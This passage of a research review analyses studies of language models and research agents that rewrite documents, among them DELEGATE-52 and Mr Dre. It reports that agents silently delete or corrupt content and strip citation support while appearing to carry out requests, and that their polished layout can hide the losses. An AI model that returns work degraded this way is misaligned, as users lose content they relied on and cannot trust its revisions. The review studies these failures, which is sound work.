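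For the library article, the share of correct answers to four factual questions fell from 81% to 42%. Most readers of the rewritten version could still give the project's cost (78%) and the level of public support (88%), but almost none could give the number of new jobs (2%) or the name of the councilman who objected (1%). Those two details had probably disappeared from most of the texts, so the result measures what the text contained more than what readers remembered.

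The credibility ratings and the recall scores come from different texts and different questionnaires, although the paper's abstract combines them into the claim that people rated the rewritten content as more credible and polished while recalling fewer facts. The results include no ratings of how polished the texts were. Readers of the shortened library article noticed that something was missing, and their rating of how much information it gave fell from 3.49 to 2.86. Readers of the rewritten privacy text gave it a lower rating for presenting multiple perspectives fairly (4.85 compared with 5.90) and felt that they understood the issue less well.

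The experiment shows that readers can find a firmer version of a hedged claim more credible, which would make that kind of change hard to notice in a revised report. It does not show that readers trust a text more after it has lost facts. The original sweetener texts were deliberately hedged or assertive, so the size of the effect for ordinary prose is uncertain.

### Text that stops changing

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about repeated revision. They had GPT-5.5 revise each of 50 abstracts from the 2025 machine learning conference ICML ten times. The changes quickly became very small, and a judge found the technical meaning intact.

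Their main measure is the edit distance between one version and the next. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and divides the total by the length of the longer text:

Δ_t = edits(V_t, V_{t+1}) / max(|V_t|, |V_{t+1}|)

A text counts as approximately converged when this distance stays below 0.02 and the word count changes by less than 3%, twice in a row. By this standard, every abstract converged. The average was 2.42 steps at the default temperature and 1.38 at a temperature of zero. At zero, the average distance was 0.059 for the first revision and 0.0003 for the tenth. With the default setting, it fell roughly along the curve

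Δ_t ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

so the part above the small remaining floor halved about every three-quarters of a step. At that temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back completely unchanged at least once, but only 56% did so in the final step. A text that survives one revision intact can still change in the next.

A revision can be harmful even when its edit distance is small, for example if it makes three damaging changes to an abstract of 180 words and 1,200 characters.

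| Change | Characters edited | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| "may reduce" becomes "reduces" | 5 | 0.004 |
| "62%" becomes "26%" | 2 | 0.002 |
| A numbered citation such as "[12]" and the space before it disappear | 5 | 0.004 |
| All three | 12 | 0.010 |

Together, these changes use only half of the permitted distance and reduce the word count by about 1%. The measure counts all characters equally, so it doesn't show whether an edit removed a qualifier or corrected a comma.

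Convergence also means that successive versions differ little from each other, not that the latest version is close to the original. A text that has lost a number can remain stable indefinitely without it. The library article, for example, settled at around nine details only after losing the other 17.

To check whether the revisions preserved meaning, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts. It gave every version the maximum of 5.0 for technical fidelity and preferred the tenth revision each time. A judge that compares versions side by side could in principle detect a missing number or qualifier, but Wu and colleagues did not test this by planting such errors, and a rating for a whole abstract is a coarse measure of a one-word change. Even with a perfect judge, finding no damaged abstracts in a sample of ten would be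 compatible with a true damage rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

Automatic similarity measures would not have settled the question either. Belem and colleagues created pairs of sentences that differed almost only in certainty, and the typical similarity score was close to 1, the maximum. Conference abstracts rarely contain citations, so the experiment has little bearing on whether revision preserves them.

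GPT-5.5 changed only about 6% of the text in its first revision and very little after that, so it had few opportunities to lose or distort facts. The small models in the translation study kept losing facts when they rephrased news articles, even though the researchers told them to preserve the meaning. The difference could come from the stronger model, the shorter chain of revisions, or the instruction.

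### What an instruction to be accurate achieves

The instructions differed a great deal between the studies, as the table shows.

| Study | Instruction | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Pass on the important parts | 100 | About a third of the marked details remain |
| Mohamed and colleagues, rephrasing | Rephrase and preserve all the meaning | 100 | The factual score is still falling at the end |
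| Belem and colleagues, repeated paraphrasing | Paraphrase the sentence | 5 | Certainty shifts early in science and continues to rise in radiology |
| Wu and colleagues | Improve the writing, preserve all content and leave good sentences alone | 10 | The text changes very little after the first few steps |

Wu and colleagues used the most cautious wording, telling the model to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing and to revise only where this produced a genuine improvement. A request to paraphrase, by contrast, requires new wording even for a sentence that needs none. But the models and texts also differed, so the table can't isolate the effect of the instruction.

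Two of the studies varied the instruction but kept the models and texts the same. Mohamed and colleagues gave Llama three translation prompts. The simplest only asked for a translation, while the strictest also said, "Do not add, omit, or modify any details from the original paragraph." Across 30 news articles, the translations kept more of the facts when the prompt was stricter, but some distortion still accumulated.

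Belem and colleagues added three requests to their prompts, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style sentences. The first two requests reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, so claims still became firmer more often than weaker. Only with the third request did claims become firmer and weaker about equally often.

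Even then, about 40% of the rewrites differed in certainty from their originals. A balanced average does little to help a reader if one claim has become too firm and another too weak. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting it if the certainty has changed, but they did not test this. Mr Dre's self-reflection instruction contains no request to preserve facts, qualifiers or citations.

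## The DELEGATE-52 test of long editing sessions

Someone who hands a document to a model often wants a series of different changes. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), all at Microsoft, simulated such sessions in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, was released in April 2026 and covers 52 professional domains, from accounting to crystallography. They tested 19 models on sequences of 20 edits. By the end, the three best models had lost about 25% of a document's content on average.

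### How an edit and its reversal make a test

To score an edited document, an evaluator normally needs a correct version for comparison, and writing one for each of thousands of edits would be expensive. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing every edit with a second one that undoes it. A model M receives the original document s with a forward instruction x→ and returns a changed document t. In a new session, it receives t with a backward instruction x← and returns a reconstruction ŝ:

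t = M(s, x→)

ŝ = M(t, x←)

If the model makes no mistakes, ŝ has the same content as s, so the original can serve as the answer key.

One of the documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The forward instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the backward instruction is to merge them into one file in chronological order. If a payment is missing from the merged ledger or has a different amount, the model has damaged the document. Other edits to the ledger convert the amounts to euros or change the accounting format.

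A session consists of ten such round trips, and each one starts from the previous reconstruction. The model gets the current files but no history of earlier edits, and it isn't told that a reversal will follow. Most documents have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some pairs repeat within a session. The documents are real files from the internet, each 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes). The model also gets 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files it doesn't need, called distractors.

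A model could get a perfect score by returning the document unchanged both times. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits. In 93.8% of them, the tested model had attempted at least part of the instruction. But 16.7% were only partial attempts, which are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high. The test also can't show whether an error arose in the forward or the backward edit.

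### Scoring a recipe

Each domain has its own program that converts a document into structured data and compares two versions. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients with their quantities and units, the steps, and the tips. The score is a weighted sum of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

recipe score = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

Reordering the ingredients or writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing the amount to 800 g does. Suppose a reconstruction keeps every step, loses all the tips and scores 0.9 for ingredients because of the butter error. Its total is 0.36 + 0.4 + 0, or 76%. The missing tips lower the score by 20 points and the butter error by only 4, although the butter error could do more to ruin the dish. A loss of 25% therefore means 25 points on a weighted scale, not that a quarter of the words are wrong.

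Laban and colleagues also tested whether a general-purpose measure could replace these programs. On about 4,600 pairs of documents of similar length, the best alternative was GPT 5.4 as an LLM judge, but the rank correlation between its scores and the programs' scores was only 0.47. Some of the disagreement may come from the weights in the programs. Still, LLM judges tended to score damaged documents too high when the documents closely resembled the originals. This is another reason for caution about the judge in Wu and colleagues' test of revised abstracts.

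### Scores after 20 edits

The table shows the average scores of seven models, in percent, and the average over all 19.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
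| GPT 5 Nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| Average of all 19 | 82.8 | 58.3 | 49.6 |

The average model lost about half of the content. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test can be a poor guide to a long session.

Results also varied by domain. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Python code was the only domain in which most models were ready (17 of 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 domains, more than any other model. Models scored low in domains such as earnings statements and music notation. The final score was 80% or lower in over 80% of model-domain combinations.

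In a separate analysis of single round trips by GPT 5.2, repetitive documents lost slightly less and natural prose lost slightly more. Average scores ranged from 97.3% for science and engineering files to 89.9% for everyday documents such as recipes. Research reports are mostly prose, so the near-perfect results for Python are a poor guide to how well their content would survive.

### Size, length, distractors and tools

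Laban and colleagues tested the effect of size by having GPT 5.4 edit versions of five documents that ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. After two edits, the smallest versions scored 97.3% and the largest 90.1%. After 20, the scores were 91.4% and 59.9%. The researchers describe the effects of size and session length as multiplying each other, but the loss grew more slowly than a constant rate would predict. If every two edits had preserved 90.1% of what remained, the largest versions would have scored about 35% after 20 edits.

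In longer sessions of 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7%, and the decline slowed but did not level off. Theெscore fell less when the edits were repetitive. GPT 5.4 finished at about 87% after repeating the same pair of edits ten times, compared with 67% when the edits varied. This may help explain why the abstracts in Wu and colleagues' experiment settled so quickly, since GPT-5.5 received the same instruction every time. A session in which a user asks for more detail, then a new structure, then shorter sentences is closer to the varied one.

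Removing the distractors raised the final scores of four GPT models by 3 to 8 points. After only two edits, the benefit was smaller, and GPT 4.1 did slightly worse without the distractors. Research agents often have many web pages in their context while they write, so irrelevant material might cause similar losses for them, but DELEGATE-52 doesn't test this.

In the main experiment, models returned the complete text of the files. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python code, and all four did worse. GPT 5.4 dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT 4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%. The researchers point out that using tools made the models process two to five times as much input, and that short programs couldn't complete most of the tasks. IBM engineer Mihai Criveti likewise says in the company's *LLMs corrupt the documents they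 work on* that models can't use all of the very long inputs they accept and that many start to struggle at around 10,000 tokens.

The design of the tools may also have contributed. They included no command for replacing a single passage, so a model had to write a Python script or overwrite the whole file to change one line. GPT 5.4 used only file writing in 49% of tasks and GPT 4.1 in 75%. The experiment found that these basic tools didn't help, but it didn't test a dedicated editing tool.

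### Sudden losses instead of steady decay

Damage in DELEGATE-52 tends to be concentrated in some sessions, even though the averages in the table fall smoothly, as if each edit did a little damage. Four documents can average 75% because each has lost a quarter of its content, or because three are intact and one is destroyed. The results are closer to the second pattern.

Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. The table shows how often these failures occurred and the average number of points a model lost per session to critical failures and to smaller drops.

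| Model | Sessions with a critical failure | Points lost to critical failures | Points lost to smaller drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 49.7% | 26.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 55.2% | 26.4 | 6.3 |
| GPT 5 | 71.5% | 51.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79.5% | 49.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT 4o | 96.4% | 89.6 | 4.1 |

Critical failures account for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. Smaller drops add up to between 3 and 8 points per session for every model, with no clear advantage for the stronger ones. The stronger models do better mainly because they have critical failures later and in fewer sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in 62% of its sessions. If the averages in the table cover all sessions, as they appear to, its remaining sessions lost an average of about 50 points to critical failures.

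Finding a document intact after a few edits therefore gives little assurance that the next edit won't damage it. If the decay were steady, an early check would at least reveal the rate of loss.

Part of the pattern could come from the scoring. A program that reads structured files may reject a large section because of one syntax error, even if most of the words are still there. Laban and colleagues adjusted their programs to handle common errors of this kind but acknowledge that some weaknesses probably remain. A misplaced bracket would do much less harm in a prose report.

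They also separated missing content from altered content in 38 domains. Let p be the share of the original number of elements that the new version contains, up to a maximum of 1, and let s be the score. Then

deletion = 1 − p

corruption = p − s

For example, if a ledger with 50 entries comes back with 45 and scores 70%, deletion accounts for 10 points of the loss and corruption for 20. Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. The method only counts elements, so if a model drops an entry and invents another in its place, the error counts as corruption.

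Corruption is harder to notice because the document doesn't shrink. In IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends checking the word count of documents that shouldn't change. This check would catch many of GPT 4o's errors but could miss most of those from the Claude models.

### Replies to the study and its limits for cited reports

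Some press coverage of the study was inaccurate. IT Brew reported that the best models "corrupted data about one-quarter of the time", which confuses the size of the loss with its frequency. Laban, Schnabel and Neville responded to the discussion in May with Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). They call the benchmark a stress test and say it doesn't measure whether a model completed its task or satisfied the user. They add that commercial systems can reduce the damage by verifying each step and using specialised tools. This is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it.

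The post also contains no scores for newer models. The most recent GPT model in the study dates from March 2026, and the figures may already be out of date, since the GPT family's score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. *DocOps*, a separate benchmark from July 2026, offers some independent support. It tests agents that edit files in their native formats, and their performance also falls when tasks get longer or require them to preserve a document's structure. *DocOps* uses different tasks and scoring, so it doesn't replicate the 25% figure.

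DELEGATE-52 differs from self-revision because its starting documents come from other people, so the experiment can't show whether a model treats its own draft more or less carefully. Its edits are also precise and reversible. Laban and colleagues exclude requests such as "improve the writing style" because many different results would be acceptable, which is also true of a request to reflect on a report and revise it. A model revising a report may have good reason to delete a weak claim, but in DELEGATE-52 any content still missing after the round trip counts as damage.

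The scores also don't measure whether a source supports a claim, or whether the claim is true. A model that moved a citation to the wrong sentence might lose points if the program for that domain compared citations, but no program opens the cited page. If the original Hack Club ledger contained a wrong amount, a model would have to preserve the mistake to get a perfect score.

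## The Mr Dre test of report revision by five research agents

Mr Dre uses the kind of open-ended request that DELEGATE-52 leaves out. Chen and colleagues had five research agents write reports and then revise them up to three times. The agents usually made the requested changes, but they also dropped or weakened other content in their drafts. The paper appeared in January 2026, and Chen and colleagues presented it in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

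### Questions, agents and requests

Chen and colleagues took their questions from three existing collections that pair each question with a checklist of what a good report should contain. They used all 101 questions from ResearchRubrics (2025), 100 of the 214 in Dr. Bench and all 65 in ResearcherBench, which covers only artificial intelligence. The checklists average about 26 criteria in ResearchRubrics, 14 in Dr. Bench and 13 in ResearcherBench. The questions are hard enough that a first draft usually misses something, so a revision has room to improve it.

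| Agent | Underlying model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | o4-mini-deep-research |
| Sonar Deep Research, from Perplexity | Perplexity discloses little about it |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | GPT-4.1-mini, with GPT-4.1-nano for summaries |
| Tongyi Deep Research | Its own open model |
| DR Tulu | Its own open model |

Each agent revised its first drafts under three conditions. In the self-reflection condition, it received only the standard instruction to reflect and revise. In the other two, it received either a content request, which named one item missing from the draft, or a format request, which concerned only structure, style or presentation.

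To produce a content request, an LLM judge first scores the draft on every criterion and briefly justifies each score. A program then picks one criterion at random from those the draft did not fully meet. GPT-4.1-mini uses the judge's justification to turn that criterion into one or two conversational sentences. One request was for the agent to explain how a project called S1 shows that small, high-quality datasets can match much larger ones.

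Two of the researchers wrote 21 templates for format requests, such as adding a glossary or putting the main findings in bold. A model receives three of these at random, picks the one that best suits the draft and adapts it to the topic.

Two of the researchers also checked 50 requests of each kind. They rated all of them as natural, at least 90% as specific to the draft and 98% as concrete enough to act on. They judged that none of the 50 format requests required a change to existing content. The raters knew that a model had written the requests, so their ratings of naturalness are weak evidence.

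Some of the templates also fit poorly with a demand to preserve everything. One asks for language that a reader with no prior knowledge can follow, and an agent might reasonably drop a technical detail to do so. In other respects, the requests are probably easier than real ones. Chen and colleagues note that real users can be ambiguous or contradict themselves, which the simulation does not reproduce.

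### Three scores for a revision

The judge, also GPT-4.1-mini, gives each criterion i a score sᵢ of 0 if the report does not cover it, 0.5 if it covers it partly and 1 if it covers it fully. Each criterion also has a weight wᵢ for its importance. Then

coverage = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where the sum below the line includes only positive weights. ResearchRubrics has some criteria with negative weights, for content that a report should not contain, such as misinformation. A report reaches 100% if it has all the required content and none of the unwanted content.

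The other two scores compare a revision with the version before it:

incorporation rate = requested items that now have full marks / requested items

break rate = previously covered criteria whose score fell / previously covered criteria

For a format request, a judge instead compares the two versions and decides whether the agent followed the request. In the break rate, "previously covered" includes criteria that the earlier version covered only partly. For a criterion with a negative weight, a break means the revision added unwanted content.

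Suppose a checklist has ten criteria of equal weight, and a draft fully covers six and misses four. A user asks for one of the missing items, and the agent adds it.

| What else the revision does | Incorporation rate | Break rate | Coverage (60% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Reduces two covered items to partial coverage | 100% | 33% | 60% |
| Deletes two covered items | 100% | 33% | 50% |
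| Deletes two covered items and adds two others that were missing | 100% | 33% | 70% |

The break rate is 33% in three of these cases, although coverage ranges from 50% to 70%. A weakened item counts the same as a deleted one, and improvements elsewhere do not count. A high break rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the report became less complete overall, only that the revision weakened or deleted many of its items.

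### What one revision changed

The agents fulfilled 90.2% to 93.6% of the content requests. Four agents fulfilled 91.1% to 98.5% of the format requests, and Sonar fulfilled 85.5%. The next table shows the break rates in percent, with averages calculated from the published figures.

| Agent | Self-reflection | Content request | Format request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.9 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 19.8 |
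| Sonar | 20.5 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 27.5 |
| LangChain | 8.5 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| Tongyi | 9.9 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 21.5 |
| DR Tulu | 11.4 | 23.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| Average | 13.0 | 31.5 | 20.7 | 21.8 |

The paper's abstract reports that agents regress on 16–28% of "previously covered content and citation quality". This range runs from the lowest to the highest agent average in the last column, so it doesn't show the large differences between kinds of request. LangChain's break rate, for example, was more than four times as high after a content request as after self-reflection. The range also covers only checklist content. Chen and colleagues score citations separately, and those scores mostly fell too.

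Changes in coverage show whether gains elsewhere made up for the breaks. The table gives simple averages over the three collections, and changes are in percentage points.

| Agent | First draft | Self-reflection | Content request | Format request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 57.7% | −2.1 | −5.9 | −3.2 |
| Sonar | 68.7% | −5.9 | −10.1 | −14.5 |
| LangChain | 58.3% | +3.6 | −8.5 | −6.4 |
| Tongyi | 55.4% | −0.3 | −5.0 | −7.4 |
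| DR Tulu | 57.0% | −0.5 | +0.3 | −2.1 |

In content requests, the user told the agent exactly what to add. In a subset of 75 questions, adding the one requested item and changing nothing else would have raised coverage by about 5 points. Four of the agents instead produced less complete reports than before. Coverage changed little for the fifth, DR Tulu, by between −2.7 and +2.5 points depending on the collection.

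A format request should leave coverage unchanged, but coverage fell for every agent in every collection, by between 1.0 and 16.2 points.

LangChain's gain after self-reflection is the clearest improvement, at 3.2 to 3.8 points across all three collections. The revised reports contained about 11 more claims than the drafts, which had 62 on average, so at least part of the gain may come from added material. Tongyi and DR Tulu hardly changed in coverage after self-reflection, although about a tenth of their covered criteria got worse, so other criteria must have improved by a similar amount.

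Sonar wrote the most complete first drafts and lost the most in revision. Its reports averaged 9,452 tokens, about twice the length of the other agents' reports, and Mr Dre does not penalize length. As in the puzzle experiments by Tyen and colleagues, a better first version leaves more room for revision to make it worse.

After self-reflection, Sonar's presentation score rose by 2.5 to 6.0 points, depending on the collection, while its coverage fell by 5.2 to 7.3 points. Mr Dre scores presentation with ten yes-or-no questions about features such as headings, tables and clear sentences. A reader who judged the revised reports by layout and style could have thought they had improved.

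### Three requests in a row

To test longer sessions, Chen and colleagues used 25 questions from each collection on which every agent's first draft had missed at least four criteria. Each agent then received three content requests in turn, each naming one missing item. The researchers compared the results with an ideal reviser that adds every requested item and loses nothing.

| Agent | First draft | After one request | After two | After three | Ideal after three | Final gap |
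|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50.0% | 46.3% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 68.2% | 9.2 |
| Sonar | 59.4% | 52.1% | 54.6% | 53.3% | 78.8% | 25.5 |
| LangChain | 50.8% | 41.1% | 51.9% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 13.3 |
| Tongyi | 46.8% | 45.7% | 47.0% | 47.4% | 68.1% | 20.7 |
| DR Tulu | 50.1% | 50.7% | 58.3% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 10.8 |

Repeated requests improved the reports from OpenAI, LangChain and DR Tulu, which finished 7 to 10 points above their first drafts. Tongyi's score barely changed, and Sonar's ended 6 points below its first draft even though users had named three things for it to add. OpenAI fell about 9 points behind the ideal in its first revision and remained about that far behind, while Sonar's gap more than doubled between the first and third revisions.

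The ideal is not a strict upper limit, because an agent can also cover criteria that nobody mentioned. LangChain did this in its self-reflections.

Break rates help explain why the agents' results diverged across revisions. The average rate for OpenAI, LangChain and DR Tulu fell from 33% in the first revision to 21% in the third. The rates for Sonar and Tongyi stayed at around 30% or higher, which cancelled most of what the requests added.

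Some of the lost content came from earlier fixes. After the first request, Sonar's reports fully covered 90% of the requested items. After the third, they fully covered only 66% of all items requested so far. That figure includes the newest item, which Sonar added 89% of the time, so if each request counts equally, only about 55% of the items from the first two requests were still fully covered. Tongyi also ended at 66%, while LangChain did best with 82%.

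The agents still had the earlier requests and drafts in their input, but this did not prevent them from undoing their own corrections.

Repeated self-reflection gave no steady improvement either. After three passes on the same 75 questions, coverage had fallen by 2 to 3 points for OpenAI, Tongyi and DR Tulu and by 6 points for Sonar. LangChain's coverage rose from 50.8% to 54.5% after the first pass, fell to 47.5% after the second and reached 55.3% after the third. Testing LangChain for only one pass would have suggested that self-reflection helps, while stopping after two would have suggested that it hurts.

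### Several items in one request

Chen and colleagues also had users name up to four missing items in the same message. Agents broke an average of 32% of previously covered criteria when users named one item and 20% when users named four. The agents still added about nine in ten of the requested items.

The two experiments suggest that it is better to send comments together. With three items in one message, every agent ended with higher coverage than after three messages with one item each. The advantage was about 1 point for LangChain, 5 for OpenAI, 6 for DR Tulu, 11 for Tongyi and 16 for Sonar. The comparison is not exact, because the later single requests responded to newer drafts and could name items that the agent had lost in earlier rewrites. But a single message means one rewrite instead of three, so the agent has fewer chances to lose something.

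It is less clear why a longer request does less damage within a single rewrite. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents edit less disruptively when they have more to fix, and that specific requests cause more aggressive edits than self-reflection does. Each explanation fits one comparison, but together they don't give a simple rule, because break rates are low with no named item, highest with one, and lower again with four.

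The scoring method may account for a small part of the drop. A request can name an item that the draft partly covers, and the scoring treats that item as previously covered. If the agent completes the item, it can't count as broken, so fewer criteria can count as broken when a request names more items.

### How strong the evidence is

Chen and colleagues found that break rates were significantly above zero for every agent at every step (p < 0.001). This result shows very little, because a break rate can't be negative and its average is above zero as soon as one criterion in one report gets a lower score. That could happen because the judge read a reworded passage differently, even if the rest of the report had improved. A second test, which found that agents fall short of the ideal reviser, is also weak, because an agent would have to be almost perfect to pass it.

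The fall in coverage is stronger evidence, because coverage can move in either direction. For each question, the researchers subtracted the draft's coverage from the revision's, then tested whether the average difference across questions was below zero. They ran one test for each combination of the five agents and three kinds of request, 15 in total.

| Request | Agents with a significant fall in coverage | Other agents |
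|---|---|---|
| Format | All five | None |
| Content | OpenAI, Sonar, LangChain, Tongyi | DR Tulu (p = 0.565) |
| Self-reflection | OpenAI, Sonar | LangChain (p = 1.0), Tongyi (p = 0.315), DR Tulu (p = 0.059) |

All eleven significant results have p-values of 0.002 or less, so they would remain significant after a strict correction for running 15 tests. LangChain's p-value is 1.0 because the test was only for a decrease in coverage, and its coverage rose. For self-reflection, Chen and colleagues established a decrease for only two of the five agents, although they summarise the results as a decrease "in all feedback settings".

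Random differences between two drafts by the same agent can raise the break rate, but they should not lower average coverage. In the longer sessions, chance alone should even have raised the next version's score slightly, because the researchers picked 75 questions on which the first drafts had done poorly, and some of those drafts were probably just unlucky.

All of these results depend on the judge, so Chen and colleagues checked a sample of 30 criteria that it had scored as satisfied in a draft and broken in the revision. Two of the researchers marked whether they agreed with each of the 60 judgments, with half a point for partial agreement. Agreement was 95.0% for the drafts and 96.7% for the revisions, so the judge was apparently no less accurate on reworded text.

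The check included only apparent breaks, so it could not reveal content that a revision had lost without the judge noticing. The raters also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which can bias people toward agreeing with it. *ResearchRubrics* had people write all 2,593 of its criteria partly to avoid this kind of bias, which can arise when people only verify a model's work.

Other studies give reason for more caution. *Autorubric* (2026) compared different LLM judges on ResearcherBench, one of Mr Dre's three collections. The judges gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 78.5% of the criteria, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect). They disagreed most on criteria that call for critical analysis, where their verdicts differed 27.9% of the time.

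*DRBench Pro* (2026) tested three judges against human labels on 3,695 decisions. All three matched the labels better on a yes-or-no scale than on one that, like Mr Dre's, has a middle level. Some of that difference is expected because fewer options leave less room for disagreement. The middle level matters for Mr Dre, which counts a fall from full to partial coverage as a break.

Mr Dre reduces these problems by using the same judge for both versions, so a judge that is too lenient raises both scores. Noise in the judgments also can't easily explain the differences between requests. With the same questions and judge, LangChain's break rate was 8.5% after self-reflection and 38.6% after a content request. However, GPT-4.1-mini judged the reports, wrote the content requests and served as LangChain's main model. Repeating the scoring with a judge from another developer would show whether this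 overlap affected the ranking of the agents.

The results may also not apply to stronger models. OpenAI's larger o3-deep-research costs an estimated $5 to $8 per report, so Chen and colleagues tested it on only ten questions from ResearchRubrics. Its break rates were 4.6% after self-reflection, 19.1% after content requests and 8.4% after format requests, all lower than the smaller OpenAI model's averages in the main experiment. But its coverage fell by 11.3 points after content requests, compared with 6.6 for the smaller model on all of ResearchRubrics. Chen and colleagues conclude that a stronger model alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Ten questions are too few to establish that, since one or two badly damaged reports could produce most of an 11-point fall.

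## What happened to citations in the Mr Dre test

A revision can keep a report's content but lose the evidence for it, and coverage would not show this loss, so Chen and colleagues also scored citation faithfulness, which is based only on cited claims, and claim groundedness, which is based on all claims. They left out Tongyi, whose training did not include writing citations. For the other four agents, the table gives simple averages over the three question collections, with changes in percentage points.

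| Agent | Score | First draft | Self-reflection | Content request | Format request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Faithfulness | 69.1% | −6.6 | −14.5 | −14.4 |
| OpenAI | Groundedness | 34.6% | −6.0 | −9.6 | −9.5 |
| Sonar | Faithfulness | 74.5% | −61.3 | −19.5 | −33.8 |
| Sonar | Groundedness | 61.8% | −53.7 | −15.2 | −29.5 |
| LangChain | Faithfulness | 76.4% | −5.5 | −6.9 | −3.6 |
| LangChain | Groundedness | 45.9% | −5.3 | −11.6 | −8.9 |
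| DR Tulu | Faithfulness | 69.0% | −4.1 | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| DR Tulu | Groundedness | 52.5% | −1.2 | −3.7 | +0.8 |

Across the 36 combinations of agent, request and collection, faithfulness fell in 35 and groundedness in 33. All four exceptions came from DR Tulu, and in those no score rose by more than 2.7 points. Chen and colleagues ran significance tests only on the changes in coverage, so DR Tulu's small changes in citation scores could be noise. Noise is much less likely to explain the changes for the other agents, whose scores fell in every collection, though by different amounts. After a format request, for example, OpenAI's faithfulness fell by 8.8 points on Dr. Bench and by 19.9 on ResearchRubrics.

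The revisions that damaged content least were not always the safest for citations. OpenAI's agent broke about half as many covered criteria after format requests as after content requests, but its citation faithfulness fell by the same amount. Sonar had its lowest break rate after self-reflection, but it also lost nearly all of its citation support in those revisions.

### Four patterns in the claim counts

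A lower percentage can mean that a report has fewer supported claims, more unsupported ones, or both. Chen and colleagues therefore also published the average number of claims, claims with a citation, claims supported by a cited page, and citations per report. The table shows four cases, with the first draft's count followed by the revision's.

| Agent and request | Claims | Cited claims | Supported claims | Citations |
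|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content request | 64.0 → 55.5 | 29.3 → 23.0 | 20.6 → 11.4 | 15.2 → 8.6 |
| Sonar, self-reflection | 153.1 → 122.7 | 125.8 → about 25 | 96.4 → 9.4 | 31.9 → 8.7 |
| LangChain, self-reflection | 62.0 → 72.6 | 35.7 → 40.5 | 27.3 → 29.0 | 18.3 → 19.2 |
| DR Tulu, self-reflection | 84.5 → 83.3 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 43.0 → 41.4 | 18.7 → 18.3 |

When OpenAI's agent revised its reports, it lost 13% of its claims but 45% of its supported claims, partly because it cited fewer claims. Its citations also became less reliable. Supported claims fell by 9.2 but cited claims by only 6.3, so the number of cited claims without support must have risen, from 8.7 to 11.6.

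After a format request, which should not have affected the sources, the same agent made almost as many claims as before (62.9), but the number without any citation rose from 34.7 to 40.0.

Chen and colleagues write that OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations. The 7.0 matches their table, but the 11.2 does not. The table lists losses of 2.4, 6.6 and 6.7 citations for the three kinds of request, an average of 5.2, and the largest loss in any single collection is 9.2. By the table's figures, the agent lost about a third of its supported claims and about a third of its citations.

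Sonar's result after self-reflection is the most extreme, with no citations at all in 68% of its revised reports. If those reports were otherwise typical, they account for about 66 of the 87 supported claims that the average report lost. The other 21 must have disappeared from reports that still had citations. Those reports had about 27 citations each, not far below the 32 in the average first draft, but the cited pages supported only about 40% of the cited claims, down from 77% before revision.

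For Sonar's format requests, however, 21% of the revised reports had no citations. By the same calculation, that accounts for only about 20 of the 54 supported claims lost per report. Most of the loss came from reports that kept their citations.

Sonar's content requests on ResearchRubrics isolate this kind of damage, because no revised report there lost all its citations. The average number of cited claims barely changed, from 116.5 to 115.5, but the number supported by the cited pages fell from 85.1 to 56.2, or from nearly three-quarters of cited claims to about half.

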